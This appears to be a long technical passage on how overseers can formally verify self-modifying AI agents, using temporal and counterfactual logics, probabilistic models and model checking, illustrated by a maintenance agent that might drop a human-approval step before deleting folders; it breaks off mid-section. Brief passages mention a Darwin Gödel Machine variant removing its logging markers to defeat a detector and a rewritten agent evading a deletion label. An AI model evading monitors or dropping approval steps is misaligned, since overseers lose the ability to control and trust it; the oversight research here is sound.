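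LTL, CTL and PCTL describe one run at a time. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced HyperLTL, which adds "for all runs" (∀) and "for some run" (∃) to LTL and marks each label with the run it belongs to. A natural first attempt at question 3 is to require that, whenever two runs have the same inputs throughout, the new version never deletes something at a step where the old one refuses. Unfortunately this misses the very cases that matter. Once the new version has deleted a folder, later inputs will probably differ between the runs, because one server has the folder and the other doesn't. The two runs then don't have the same inputs throughout, so the requirement no longer applies to them. It is better to compare the runs only up to the point where their inputs part:

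∀π ∀π′. ¬(del_π ∧ refuse_π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′)

Here π is any run of the new version, π′ is any run of the old one, and *in* is the input.

Two short runs are enough to refute this formula. Clarkson and Schneider proved that a hyperproperty of this sort is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of two systems running side by side, so an overseer can check the pair with ordinary tools.

"Would have refused" is ambiguous if the old version acts partly at random, as language models usually do. The formula above forbids anything that the old version refuses in even one of its possible runs. Replacing ∀π′ with ∃π′, and requiring the two runs to have the same inputs for as long as the comparison lasts, gives a much weaker requirement that the old version would have complied in at least one run. Testing can't show that this requirement is violated, because the old version might still comply in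 a later run, however many times it has refused. The requirement is also harder to check. According to Finkbeiner, checking formulas that use only ∀ takes memory that grows with the logarithm of the model's size, but a single switch from ∀ to ∃ can make it grow polynomially, and each further switch adds an exponential. Most overseers probably mean "would usually have refused", which needs a logic that can express probabilities and compare several runs.

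A rewrite that only removes some of a system's possible behaviours preserves every property of single runs, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen nondeterministically. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but if a rewrite removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. An overseer who cares about confidentiality therefore can't accept a rewrite just because it adds no new behaviour. The formula for question 3 doesn't have this problem, because removing runs can't create a forbidden pair.

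### What "if it had done otherwise" means

Question 4 is about a run that never happened, so the overseer has to specify which imaginary run it refers to. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker gave the best-known answer in the late 1960s and early 1970s. On their account, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if C is true in the closest possible worlds where A is true. Stalnaker assumed there is always a single closest world. Lewis allowed ties, as well as cases where no world is closest because there is always a closer one. For Lewis, the conditional is true if some world with both A and C is closer than any world with A but without C. If A is true in no possible world, the conditional is automatically true.

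Extra detail can reverse the answer to a what-if question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a match that would have lit if struck, but not if struck in a room without oxygen. Likewise, an answer about one rewrite may not hold when that rewrite is combined with another.

The account depends on what "close" means, and Lewis first defined it as overall similarity to the actual world. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with a story in which President Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles. If Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so the overall similarity definition wrongly implies that there would have been no war.

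The maintenance agent raises the same problem. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, apply the closest-world account to runs, and have the user choose which labels to track. One run is at least as close to the recording as another if, wherever the first differs from the recording on a tracked label, the other differs there too. Compare two imaginary runs with the same jobs as the recorded one:

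| Run | Rule from job 20 | Disk fault at job 31 | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A | No | Survives |
| Imaginary run 1 | B | No | Lost |
| Imaginary run 2 | B | Yes, and it blocks the deletion | Survives |

Suppose the overseer tracks the rule and the disk faults. Run 1 differs from the recording only in the rule, while run 2 differs in both, so run 1 is closer and the folder would have been lost. Now suppose the overseer tracks the rule and the fate of the folder. Run 2 then differs only in the rule, while run 1 differs in both, so run 2 is closer and the folder would have survived. The answer therefore depends on what the overseer tracks, even when the recording and the question stay the same.

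Tracking all three labels doesn't help, because each imaginary run then differs from the actual run in a way the other doesn't, so neither is closer. Lewis's rule needs only one suitable run, so applying it directly makes both "the folder would have been lost" and "the folder would have survived" true. Finkbeiner and Siber noticed this problem with an elevator that could reach the top floor early or late, and they proposed a stricter "would". It requires that, for every run that meets the condition, there is a run at least as close that also meets it, and that this second run and all closer runs that meet the condition have the stated outcome. Under this definition both statements are false, and we can say only that the folder might have been lost and might have survived.

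An overseer should track what comes from outside the system and the thing that the question changes, and leave outcomes out. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) also measures distance over inputs alone. This choice fits Lewis's later view that approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing. The overseer should also treat random draws that the change doesn't affect as inputs, and keep them as they were. If someone declines to bet on a coin and it lands heads, most people agree that a bet on heads would have won, which holds the toss fixed.

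With the rule, the jobs and the faults tracked, question 4 becomes

(X²⁰ G ruleB) □→ G ¬lost

where □→ is the stricter "would" and X²⁰ means "twenty steps on". It is false of the recorded run, because the closest run with rule B loses the folder. LTL and QPTL describe endless runs, so the overseer treats the recording as if its final state repeated for ever.

The definition of "would" is complicated because it has to handle endless runs. Suppose an agent that always asks had instead stopped asking for good at some point. Stopping at job 1,000 is closer to what happened than stopping at job 100, and stopping at job 10,000 is closer still, so there is no closest run. A time limit removes this problem.

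Finkbeiner and Siber proved that a computer can always decide whether these conditionals hold for a recorded run that ends in a repeating loop, if QPTL can express both the system and the measure of closeness. The computation required can be enormous, because each further layer of quantifiers can add an exponential. Finkbeiner and Siber also leave comparisons between different systems to future work, which is a more serious limitation for self-modifying systems. An overseer can still compare rules A and B by making the rule part of the system's state, so that one model contains both, but this isn't possible for a rewrite that nobody has written yet.

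An overseer can also work backwards from a bad result to its cause. Finkbeiner and colleagues give an algorithm for finding causes, which they define as properties of the inputs that hold in the run. The result must be absent from the closest runs without that property, and no narrower property may pass the same test. Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, proved that if the result is that something happens at some point, such as a wrongful deletion, its cause can also be detected within a finite stretch of the run. An overseer can therefore hope to point to a place in the log. They also proved that the description of the cause can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the description of the result, which is a good reason to keep the latter short.

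### Where formulas go wrong

A formula can be true for a useless reason. Consider a requirement that, whenever the agent asks for permission, it deletes nothing until it has an answer:

G (ask → (¬del W answer))

An agent that follows rule B satisfies this because it never asks. Logicians call such a formula *vacuously true*. The overseer can easily detect this by also checking EF ask. If that is false, the first result is uninformative. Conditionals have the same weakness, because "if the agent had done A, it would have done C" is automatically true when no run contains A. A later section covers a difficult case, in which the agent's own code makes the condition logically impossible.

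A rewrite can also make a label stop matching what it is meant to stand for. Suppose the overseer defines *del* as "the agent runs the delete command", and a rewritten agent instead moves unwanted folders into a directory that the server empties every night. The folders are still deleted, but *del* never holds and the formula for question 1 stays true. The variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed its logging markers defeated its detector in a similar way.

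Clarkson and Schneider use an *interpretation function* to map what a system concretely does to the terms in which the property is stated. After a rewrite, an overseer has to check that the old function still fits, because a proof about the old version doesn't establish this. Defining labels by effects that the fixed layer records is much safer. For example, "the folder is missing from tonight's file listing" means the same thing however the agent removed the folder.

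Finally, a formula can be true, and for the right reasons, yet leave out what the overseer cares about. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that counts down from a secret number to zero. It satisfies a strict formal policy under which users who see the same public inputs must see the same public outputs. But anyone who times the program can estimate the number, because the policy doesn't cover running time. Similarly, the maintenance agent could destroy a folder's contents without deleting anything, by overwriting every file in it.

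The most common omission is probably a requirement that the agent do its work. An agent that refuses every job never deletes anything without approval and never makes a wrongful deletion, so it scores perfectly on questions 1 and 2. This is a realistic worry because some of the optimised programs in the permission experiment by Zhang and colleagues left permitted work undone. The overseer should add a requirement such as G (start → F≤20 done), which means that the agent must finish each job within 20 steps, where each step is again a single action.

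A checking tool works only from the formula, so it cannot find an omission of this kind. Before relying on a formula, the overseer can write out a few plainly unacceptable runs and a few acceptable ones, and check whether the formula separates them. The unacceptable runs should include one in which a folder is lost by some means other than the delete command, and one in which the agent does nothing for a week.

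## Answering with a probabilistic model of the system

To check a formula, an overseer needs a description of the system to check it against. The simplest useful description is a table of probabilities. For each situation the system can be in and each action it can take there, the table gives the probability of every possible next situation. The overseer can then calculate the probability that 50 jobs under rule B involve no wrongful deletions, without running the agent. Questions about recorded runs need extra structure beyond the table. In both cases, the answer holds for the agent only as far as the table matches it.

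### Markov decision processes

The standard form of such a table is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Each state has labels such as *bad*, so temporal formulas apply to runs of the MDP. A *policy*, written π, picks an action in each state. "Markov" means the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still affects the future must be part of the state.

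For the maintenance agent, the state can be the number of jobs done so far and whether a wrongful deletion has happened. The agent has two actions, asking before it deletes and deleting without asking. Rule A is the policy that always asks, and rule B is the policy that never does. As before, a job goes wrong with probability 0.001 under A and 0.02 under B. Jobs don't affect each other in this model, so the chance of 50 clean jobs is a simple product:

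| Rule in force | Chance of 50 clean jobs |
|---|---|
| A throughout | 0.999^50 ≈ 0.951 |
| B throughout | 0.98^50 ≈ 0.364 |
| A for 25 jobs, then B | 0.999^25 × 0.98^25 ≈ 0.589 |

Rule B falls far short of the required probability of at least 0.95. Replacing rule A with rule B lowers the probability by about 0.587.

Rule A narrowly passes. If the human caught 94% of wrongful deletions instead of 95%, the figure would drop to 0.942 and rule A would fail too. If the agent followed A for 49 jobs and B for the last one, the figure would be 0.933. An agent that may choose when to switch from A to B therefore misses the requirement no matter when it switches.

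### Structural causal models

An MDP gives the chance that a run goes wrong, but not what would have happened in a particular run under another policy. For that, the overseer needs a *structural causal model*, which separates the randomness in a system from the fixed mechanisms that respond to it. The model has unobserved noise variables U, with a known probability distribution, and observable variables V. Each observable variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise, so the values of the noise variables determine the values of all the observable ones.

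An MDP takes this form:

S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)

A_t = π(S_t)

Here S_t is the state at step t, A_t is the action, and U_t is all the randomness in that step. An *intervention* replaces one of the functions and leaves the other functions and the randomness unchanged. For instance, making the commuter from the first section take the bus replaces the function that made her choice depend on when she woke up.

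Computing a counterfactual takes three steps. The first, *abduction*, is to infer from the recorded run what the noise must have been, or how likely each possibility is. The second, *action*, is to change the model. The third, *prediction*, is to run the changed model with the noise from the first step.

### A logic for replacing one policy with another

Kazemi and Paoletti built these ideas into PCFTL, which extends a version of PCTL in which every temporal operator has a time limit. Its main new operator is

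I@t.P≥p(φ)

The formula is true if φ would have had probability at least p had the change I taken effect t steps before the end of the recorded run. Writing "=?" instead of "≥p" makes the formula a query for the probability itself. In most uses, I replaces one policy with another, and time in φ is measured from the moment of the change.

If t = 0, the change happens at the last recorded state. No recorded steps follow it, so there is no noise to recover and the query is interventional. If I is also empty, the operator reduces to the ordinary P of PCTL. If t is greater than 0, the query is counterfactual, and the model reuses the noise from the last t recorded steps. A second operator, Δ, gives the difference between two changes.

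Let I stand for "rule B replaces rule A". At the start of a run, I@0.P=?(G≤50 ¬bad) is 0.364, and Δ is −0.587. If the agent has already finished 25 clean jobs, the probability that the next 25 are also clean under B is 0.98^25, or about 0.603. This is slightly higher than the 0.589 in the table because the first 25 jobs are already known to be clean.

The formula may also cover steps after the end of the record. The model then reuses the noise from the recorded steps and draws fresh noise for the later ones. Kazemi and Paoletti show why this matters with a robot that hits no obstacle in either the recorded run or the counterfactual one. The two policies look equally safe, but one may have left the robot in a much worse position for the steps that follow.

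### A recorded run of the maintenance agent

Suppose the agent worked through 50 jobs under rule A. Wrongful deletions came up at jobs 8 and 31, and the human stopped both. Would the run also have finished without a wrongful deletion under rule B?

Abduction recovers two facts about each job: whether it contained a wrongful deletion, and whether the human would notice. The log determines the first fact for every job. The action step replaces rule A with rule B, so nobody asks the human anything. In the prediction step, the agent deletes the folder at job 8, so the counterfactual probability of a clean run is 0, although the forward-looking probability for rule B was 0.364.

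This follows from the assumption that changing the rule would not have changed the noise. Oberst and Sontag (2019) state in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that interventions cannot affect the latent factors. For the maintenance agent, this means the same requests would have arrived under either rule. That could be false if staff wrote their requests more carefully once they knew that nobody was checking. If they didn't know, the conclusion about job 8 is fairly safe, because the human had approved every earlier deletion and the two runs would have been identical up to that point. Conclusions about job 31 are less certain, because by then only one run has lost a folder.

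The result also depends on when B takes over. The run would have failed at job 31 if B had taken over after job 20 (t = 30), but it would have stayed clean if B had taken over after job 40 (t = 10), because no wrongful deletion came up in the last ten jobs. If the question also covered ten further jobs, the probability of a clean run would fall to 0.98^10, or about 0.817.

A less detailed log gives a less certain answer. Suppose the log shows only that no wrongful deletion went through in 50 jobs under A, and omits what the human stopped. Any job that would be clean under B is also clean under A, so a job that was clean under A would have been clean under B with probability 0.98/0.999. The probability that all 50 jobs would have been clean under B is then 0.383. An overseer who wants useful counterfactuals should therefore log the requests as well as the results.

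Counterfactuals show which runs would have gone differently, but they don't improve the forecast. Oberst and Sontag proved that counterfactual results, averaged over all the runs that the old policy would produce, equal the interventional result. Here 95.1% of runs under A are clean, and each of those has a 0.383 chance of being clean under B. The rest would have failed under B too. The average is 0.951 × 0.383 ≈ 0.364, the same as before.

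### When nobody knows the mechanism

The maintenance agent is easy because its noise has an obvious meaning. For most systems an overseer knows the transition probabilities and nothing about the mechanism behind them, and many different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. Oberst and Sontag illustrate the problem with four possible outcomes, whose probabilities change when one action replaces another:

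| Outcome | Old action | New action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If someone takes the old action and gets outcome 2, the table doesn't determine what the new action would have produced. One possible mechanism draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives each outcome a stretch of that range, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Outcome 2 means the number was between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the new action that stretch belongs to outcome 3. A mechanism that orders the outcomes 1, 2, 4, 3 gives outcome 4 instead. Both mechanisms match the table exactly, so no amount of data, and no experiment that tries one action at a time, can distinguish them. Statisticians say that the counterfactual is not *identified*.

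Outcome 3 is an odd answer, because the new action made it less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition that excludes such answers, which they call *counterfactual stability*. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be j only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

where p is a probability under the old action and p′ is the probability under the new one. In the example the ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4. The result could therefore have stayed at 2 or changed to 4, but it could not have become 3.

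They also found a mechanism that always meets this condition, the *Gumbel-max* model:

S_{t+1} = the state s with the highest value of log P(s | S_t, A_t) + G_s

The model scores each possible next state by adding a random number G_s to the logarithm of the state's probability, then selects the state with the highest score. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which a computer can sample by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). With this distribution, the model selects each state with exactly its given probability, so it can reproduce any MDP.

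To answer a counterfactual question, the computer draws many sets of random numbers and keeps only those that would have produced the recorded step. It then puts in the new probabilities and calculates which state each remaining set produces. In the four-outcome example, the result stays at 2 with probability 1/1.3, or about 0.77, and changes to 4 otherwise.

PCFTL uses the Gumbel-max model for every counterfactual query. This is a reasonable default, but it is an assumption that data can't test. The assumption does no harm if a step has only two outcomes, such as "clean" and "wrongful deletion", and the overseer accepts stability. Oberst and Sontag proved that, with two outcomes, stability implies an older condition known to identify the counterfactual. For the maintenance agent with the poorer log, the result is again 0.383.

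### What the PCFTL experiments found

Kazemi and Paoletti tested the logic in two sets of experiments, both in small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid had to reach a goal within ten steps without entering an unsafe area. Each move had a 0.1 probability of differing from the one the policy had chosen. They compared a deliberately poor policy with an optimal one, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. Each repetition used 100 recorded runs of the poor policy and 20 draws of the noise to estimate the counterfactuals.

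The optimal policy would have done clearly better on the same runs, though by a smaller margin if it had taken over one step later. The researchers also compared counterfactual results, averaged over many runs, with results from running the new policy. The two distributions were indistinguishable, as the theory requires. This is a good check on the sampling, but it can't support the Gumbel-max assumption, because any mechanism that fits the MDP would pass it.

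The second set used MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds with tasks such as finding a key and opening a door. In four 6-by-6 worlds, the researchers trained one neural network for 10 million steps and another for 200. They checked whether each had at least a 90% chance of completing its task within 50 steps. The well-trained network passed in all four worlds. The undertrained one failed in all of them, whether it took over at the start of a recorded run or ten steps in.

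The computer reached these verdicts by *statistical model checking*, which samples runs from the model instead of calculating the probability exactly. It used Wald's sequential test, which stops sampling as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Here the test compares two hypotheses, a success rate of 92% and one of 88%. It keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.88/0.92, and each failure multiplies it by 0.12/0.08. The test accepts the higher rate if the ratio falls to about 0.21 and the lower rate if it reaches 16. From the start, 36 successes in a row would be enough to accept the higher rate, and seven failures in a row would be enough to accept the lower one.

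No verdict took more than 125 samples, but the task was easy because the test had to separate a fully trained network from one with almost no training. Rewrites that an overseer has to judge will often differ much less. Rule A's 0.951 is so close to the required 0.95 that a test with the same two-point margin could return either verdict. Estimating that figure to within 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million simulated runs by the bound that Kazemi and Paoletti use. A computer can do that for a model this small, but exact calculation is better where it is possible.

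They did not try nested queries, in which one what-if question contains another, such as "If the agent had adopted rule B at job 20, would it have reached a point from which going back to A gave better odds than staying with B?" The number of samples grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. Overseers of self-modifying systems will want to ask such questions, because one rewrite leads to another. However, not every sequence of changes needs nesting. "B from job 20 to job 30, then A again" is a single policy if the state includes the job number.

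### Bounds that don't depend on the mechanism

An overseer who doesn't trust the Gumbel-max assumption can ask for the range of counterfactual probabilities across every mechanism consistent with the MDP. The direct method treats each value of the noise as a list of what would happen in every state under every action. There are |S|^(|S| × |A|) such lists, or 10^20 for ten states and two actions. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that searching through them is unnecessary, because short formulas give the highest and lowest counterfactual probabilities. These formulas involve only the recorded state and action and the queried state and action.

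They do make two optional assumptions about the mechanism, counterfactual stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*. Monotonicity requires that observing an outcome never makes it less likely in the counterfactual, and that an outcome that could have happened but didn't never becomes more likely. The Gumbel-max model violates the second requirement. In a small example, a state that did not occur in the recorded step had a probability of 0.60 under the new action, but its counterfactual probability rose to 0.65.

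In the four-outcome example, their formulas bound the chance of staying at outcome 2 between 0.5 and 1. The Gumbel-max figure of 0.77 is inside that range, but there is no special reason to prefer it to the other values. Without the two assumptions, the range is 0 to 1, which is uninformative.

The bounds are much narrower for the maintenance agent. For the log that shows only 50 clean jobs under A, the formulas give a chance between 0.364 and 0.383 that the run would have been clean under B. Dropping both assumptions changes the lower bound only in the fourth decimal place. The range is narrow because nearly every job is clean under A, so the record contains little information that could lead different mechanisms to different answers. The researchers' experiments show the same pattern, with bounds that were on average 0.08 wide in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.55 wide in a version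 where moves often went astray.

Lally and colleagues also used the bounds to find policies that would do well in the worst case, and compared them with policies chosen by the Gumbel-max method. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the average worst-case score was 1,660 for their policies and −85 for the Gumbel-max ones. Their method also built its counterfactual models 4 to 251 times faster. The Gumbel-max policies sometimes scored higher on average, so protecting against a wrong mechanism can reduce performance if the mechanism is right. An overseer deciding about deployment should usually accept that reduction in exchange for the protection.

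The probabilities in the MDP may be wrong as well, because they are typically estimated from a limited number of runs. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each probability with a confidence interval and derives bounds that cover both this uncertainty and uncertainty about the causal mechanism. In one grid world, the true value of the new policy was 333. The average bounds were 183 to 398 with 10,000 recorded runs and 241 to 389 with a million. With the exact probabilities, they would still have been 249 to 387. Most of the remaining width therefore comes from not knowing the mechanism, and more data won't remove that part.

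For the maintenance agent, uncertainty about the probabilities is the bigger problem. Suppose the 2% comes from finding 20 wrongful deletions in 1,000 jobs. A 95% confidence interval for the true share then runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Across that interval, the chance of 50 clean jobs ranges from 0.21 to 0.55 under rule B, and from 0.93 to 0.97 under rule A. Rule B still clearly fails, but the overseer can no longer tell whether rule A passes.

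The 2026 method also finds the smallest number of changed actions that would have guaranteed a given expected result. In one recorded run that ended in a fire, changing one action let most counterfactual paths avoid the fire, but none reached the goal. Changing two let more than 60% reach it. An overseer could apply the same analysis to a bad test run containing several rewrites, to find the fewest that would have had to go differently.

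### When the recorded run stops mattering

A counterfactual run can drift so far from the recorded one that the record no longer influences its probabilities. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this happens in the Gumbel-max model whenever the recorded step and the counterfactual step have no possible next state in common. The model then returns the ordinary interventional probability instead of a counterfactual one. Their algorithm prevents this by removing actions that would take the counterfactual run beyond the record's influence. Users can relax this constraint so that the record must influence the run only once every few steps.

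Suppose the recorded next state and the state the overseer is asking about each have a probability of 0.5. If the two steps share no possible next states, the Gumbel-max model returns 0.5, but the general bounds are 0 and 1, because other mechanisms that fit the data equally well allow any value in that range. The 0.5 can therefore be mistaken for a finding about the recorded run.

Self-modifying systems are likely to drift in this way, because a lost folder changes the jobs that follow. Counterfactuals are most reliable for the first few steps after a change, and an overseer who looks further ahead should treat the result as a forecast.

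### Fitting a model to a real agent

None of this is much use unless the MDP resembles the agent. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes one way to build an approximate MDP from the agent's logs. Each state is a combination of a few hand-picked yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, and the transition probabilities come from counting how often the agent moves from one state to another. In a household example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off moved to a state with the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, which gives a probability of about 17%.

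The result is a *Markov chain*, an MDP with the policy built in. Its counts mix the agent's choices with the environment's responses, so an overseer asking about a rewrite has to estimate the two separately.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the model of the environment from the language model that acts in it. The user supplies the environment as a Markov decision process, and the tool describes each state to the language model in words and records the action it chooses. The tool builds only the states that these choices can reach, then passes the result to the model checker Storm, which calculates the exact probability of the outcome being checked. An overseer could repeat this with another language model or prompt and compare the two probabilities. The language model must decide from the current state alone, so the method covers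 an agent that keeps notes only if the notes are part of the state.

Few people have tried anything like this with full agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study in its collection that checks the plans of language model agents against PCTL formulas in this way. It does describe learning a Markov chain from logs and checking formulas against that chain as a feasible next step.

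A model can also be precise and still leave out something essential. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated this with simulated sepsis patients. They hid two variables, blood glucose and whether the patient had diabetes, then built an MDP from 1,000 patient records and used it to find a new treatment policy. The new policy scored higher than the one that had produced the records on two standard evaluation methods and on the counterfactual average, but it did worse than that original policy when they ran it in the full simulator.

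Looking at individual patients showed why. In about 10% of the records, the patient died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The MDP did not include glucose levels, so it predicted that stopping treatment would lead to a quick discharge.

An overseer can copy this procedure. After computing counterfactuals for all the recorded test runs, they can pick out those where the new version does much better according to the model and read the full logs, including everything the model leaves out. If a rewrite appears to prevent an accident and an engineer can't find a reason why, the model is probably missing something.

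### Making the version part of the state

Kazemi and Paoletti allow any intervention that leaves the set of states unchanged. Swapping rule A for rule B meets this condition. A rewrite that gives the agent a new tool might not, because the tool can lead to situations that the model doesn't contain.

Including the version in the state from the beginning avoids this problem. Each state becomes a pair (v, s), where v is the version and s is everything else. A rewrite is then an ordinary transition from (v, s) to (v′, s), and the existing logic and tools apply without modification. The nearest precedent is the 2026 paper by Lally and colleagues, who add a counter to the state to track how many more actions the counterfactual policy may change.

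Suppose that after each job under rule A, the maintenance agent has a 1% chance of adopting rule B for good. Let a_n be the probability that n jobs have gone by without a wrongful deletion and the agent still follows A, and let b_n be the same for B. Then a_0 = 1, b_0 = 0, and

a_{n+1} = 0.999 × 0.99 × a_n

b_{n+1} = 0.98 × b_n + 0.999 × 0.01 × a_n

After 50 jobs, a_50 is about 0.575 and b_50 is about 0.234, so the chance of a clean run is about 0.81. An overseer who tested only rule A and ignored the rewrite would have estimated that chance at 0.951. Forbidding the rewrite would restore it to 0.951, so the overseer can also use the model to estimate the benefit of a ban.

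The model grows quickly with the number of settings an agent can change. An agent with 20 settings that it can switch on or off has 2^20 versions, or about a million, and the model needs a separate copy of the system's other states for each one. It also requires more data, because each version needs its own transition probabilities. Lally and colleagues found that larger state spaces needed wider intervals to keep the same overall confidence, which weakened the guaranteed results. An overseer can greatly reduce the model's size and the data required by merging versions whose differences don't affect the property being checked, but has to justify each merger.

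The hardest version to model is one that nobody has written yet. The overseer can add a state for "some unknown version", but has no probabilities to put in that state's row of the table. The cautious choice is to allow every probability from 0 to 1, but then the guaranteed chance of a clean run is 0 whenever the agent can reach that state.

Only the fixed layer can improve on this. Suppose the delete command itself requires approval, as in the redesign mentioned earlier, and the human still catches 95% of wrongful deletions whatever the agent does. An unknown version can't avoid the human, but it could request a wrongful deletion in every job. With one deletion per job, the guaranteed chance of 50 clean jobs is 0.95^50, about 0.077, which is better than nothing but far below 0.95. To get a useful figure for a new version, the overseer has to wait until it exists, then examine its code or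 run it.

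## Answering from the code: model checking and symbolic execution

An overseer who has the code of a new version can sometimes prove how it will behave without running it. One way is *model checking*, which automatically checks whether every run of a modelled system has a stated property. Here the model comes from the program's instructions instead of estimated probabilities, and the answer is a definite yes or no that covers even runs no tester would think of. Most tools for this kind of model checking assume that a program's instructions stay the same while it runs. The exceptions come mainly from research on malicious software, whose writers use self-modifying code to hide from virus scanners.

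*LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Ye, 2019) gives a small example in assembly language, the readable form of a processor's instructions. The instruction at address 2 is "push 9", which stores the number 9. Another instruction then writes the byte 0c, the code for a jump, to address 2, which turns "push 9" into "jump to address 9". Address 9 holds a call to CopyFileA, a Windows function that copies files.

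The program reaches this call the next time it comes back to address 2. An analysis that treats the write as ordinary data storage marks the call as unreachable, because nothing in the original listing leads to address 9. An overseer makes the same mistake by reading an agent's current harness and ignoring the lines that let the agent edit it.

### Rules that replace rules

Touili and Ye's model for such programs, which they set out in *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019), extends an older one called a *pushdown system*. A pushdown system tracks where a program is, its control point, and what is on its *stack*, the pile of things it has put aside, such as the places to return to when a function finishes. An ordinary rule has the form

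⟨p, γ⟩ → ⟨p′, w⟩

If the program is at control point p with the symbol γ on top of the stack, it can move to p′ and replace γ with w, a string of zero or more symbols. A function call lengthens the stack and a return shortens it. Malware writers often disguise calls to the operating system as a push followed by a jump, so an analysis that ignores the stack would miss these calls.

A *self-modifying pushdown system* also has rules that replace other rules:

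p —(r₁, r₂)→ p′

This moves the program from p to p′, removes rule r₁ and adds rule r₂. The set of rules now in force is the *phase*, written θ. A modifying rule can apply only if both it and r₁ are in θ, and the new phase is

θ′ = (θ \ {r₁}) ∪ {r₂}

In the terms used so far, a phase is a version and a modifying rule is a rewrite. The rules r₁ and r₂ can themselves be modifying rules, so a program can also change how it modifies itself.

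The maintenance agent needs only two phases. Suppose each job involves one deletion. The stack plays no part here, so the rules can leave it out:

| Rule | Move | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | start → asked | Rule A: the agent asks a human |
| r₂ | start → deleted | Rule B: the agent deletes without asking |
| r₃ | asked → approved | The human approves |
| r₄ | asked → refused | The human refuses |
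| r₅ | approved → deleted | The agent deletes the folder |
| r₆ | deleted → start | The next job begins |
| r₇ | refused → start | The next job begins |

The modifying rule c is start —(r₁, r₂)→ start, which replaces asking with not asking. Phase A contains every rule except r₂, and phase B contains every rule except r₁. The agent can use c only once, because c needs r₁ to be in force.

This model assumes that the agent always follows the rule in force, which is accurate if code enforces the rule. If the rule is only a sentence in a prompt, a language model told to ask may not do so, and the model of the system leaves out that possibility.

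### Finding the run that breaks the property

The property to check is G (start → (¬del W ok)), the earlier formula for never deleting without approval. The label *ok* holds at "approved" and *del* at "deleted". An analysis that ignores c would find that the property holds, since r₂ is not initially in force.

Touili and Ye's method turns the question into a search for an endless run. It uses a *Büchi automaton*, a small machine that reads a run step by step and accepts it if the machine passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Every LTL formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. The overseer needs the automaton for the opposite of the property:

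F (start ∧ (¬ok U del))

This formula is true if, at some point, a job starts and a deletion comes before any approval. The overseer has to negate the property because Touili and Ye count a system as satisfying a formula if at least one of its runs does. Their definition suits malware, where the formula describes bad behaviour and one bad run is enough.

The automaton for this formula needs three states. It starts in "waiting" and can pick any job to watch. While in "watching", it drops the run if the human approves. If a deletion comes first, the automaton moves to "caught", the accepting state, and stays there.

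The next step is to combine the automaton with the agent. Each state of the combined system pairs a control point with an automaton state, and a move is possible only if the agent and the automaton can both make it. A modifying rule now replaces all the paired copies of r₁ with those of r₂. The agent can break the property exactly when the combined system has a run that visits "caught" infinitely often. Deciding whether any such run exists is called the *emptiness problem*. Here is one:

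| Step | Rule used | Agent | Automaton | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | start | waiting | A |
| 1 | c | start | waiting | B |
| 2 | r₂ | deleted | watching | B |
| 3 | r₆ | start | caught | B |
| 4 | r₂ | deleted | caught | B |
| 5 | r₆ | start | caught | B |

Steps 3 and 5 are identical, so the run can loop forever and the automaton accepts it. The overseer learns how the property fails: the agent adopts rule B before its first job and then deletes a folder.

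In a program with a stack, the same configuration may never occur twice, because the stack can keep growing. Touili and Ye therefore look only at the *head*, which consists of the control point, the top stack symbol and the phase. They proved that an accepting run exists exactly when the system can reach a head and then return to it through an accepting state. Rules depend only on the top of the stack, so the symbols underneath can't stop this loop from repeating. Because the number of heads is finite, the algorithm can build a graph of which heads lead to which and search it for such loops.

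Putting r₁ and r₂ in force together and ignoring phases takes less computation. This shortcut would also have found the violation above, but it can raise false alarms. Suppose one rewrite drops the question and also changes the delete command so that people can recover deleted folders for a month. The shortcut would include an agent that drops the question and still deletes permanently, though no version does both. Tracking the phase excludes such mixtures.

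### What the check costs

Since the number of phases is finite, it is possible to build the phase into the control point and get an ordinary pushdown system, much as the version can be part of the state in an MDP. Unfortunately the number of control points then grows exponentially with the number of rules. Touili and Ye compared this translation with their direct method on randomly generated systems:

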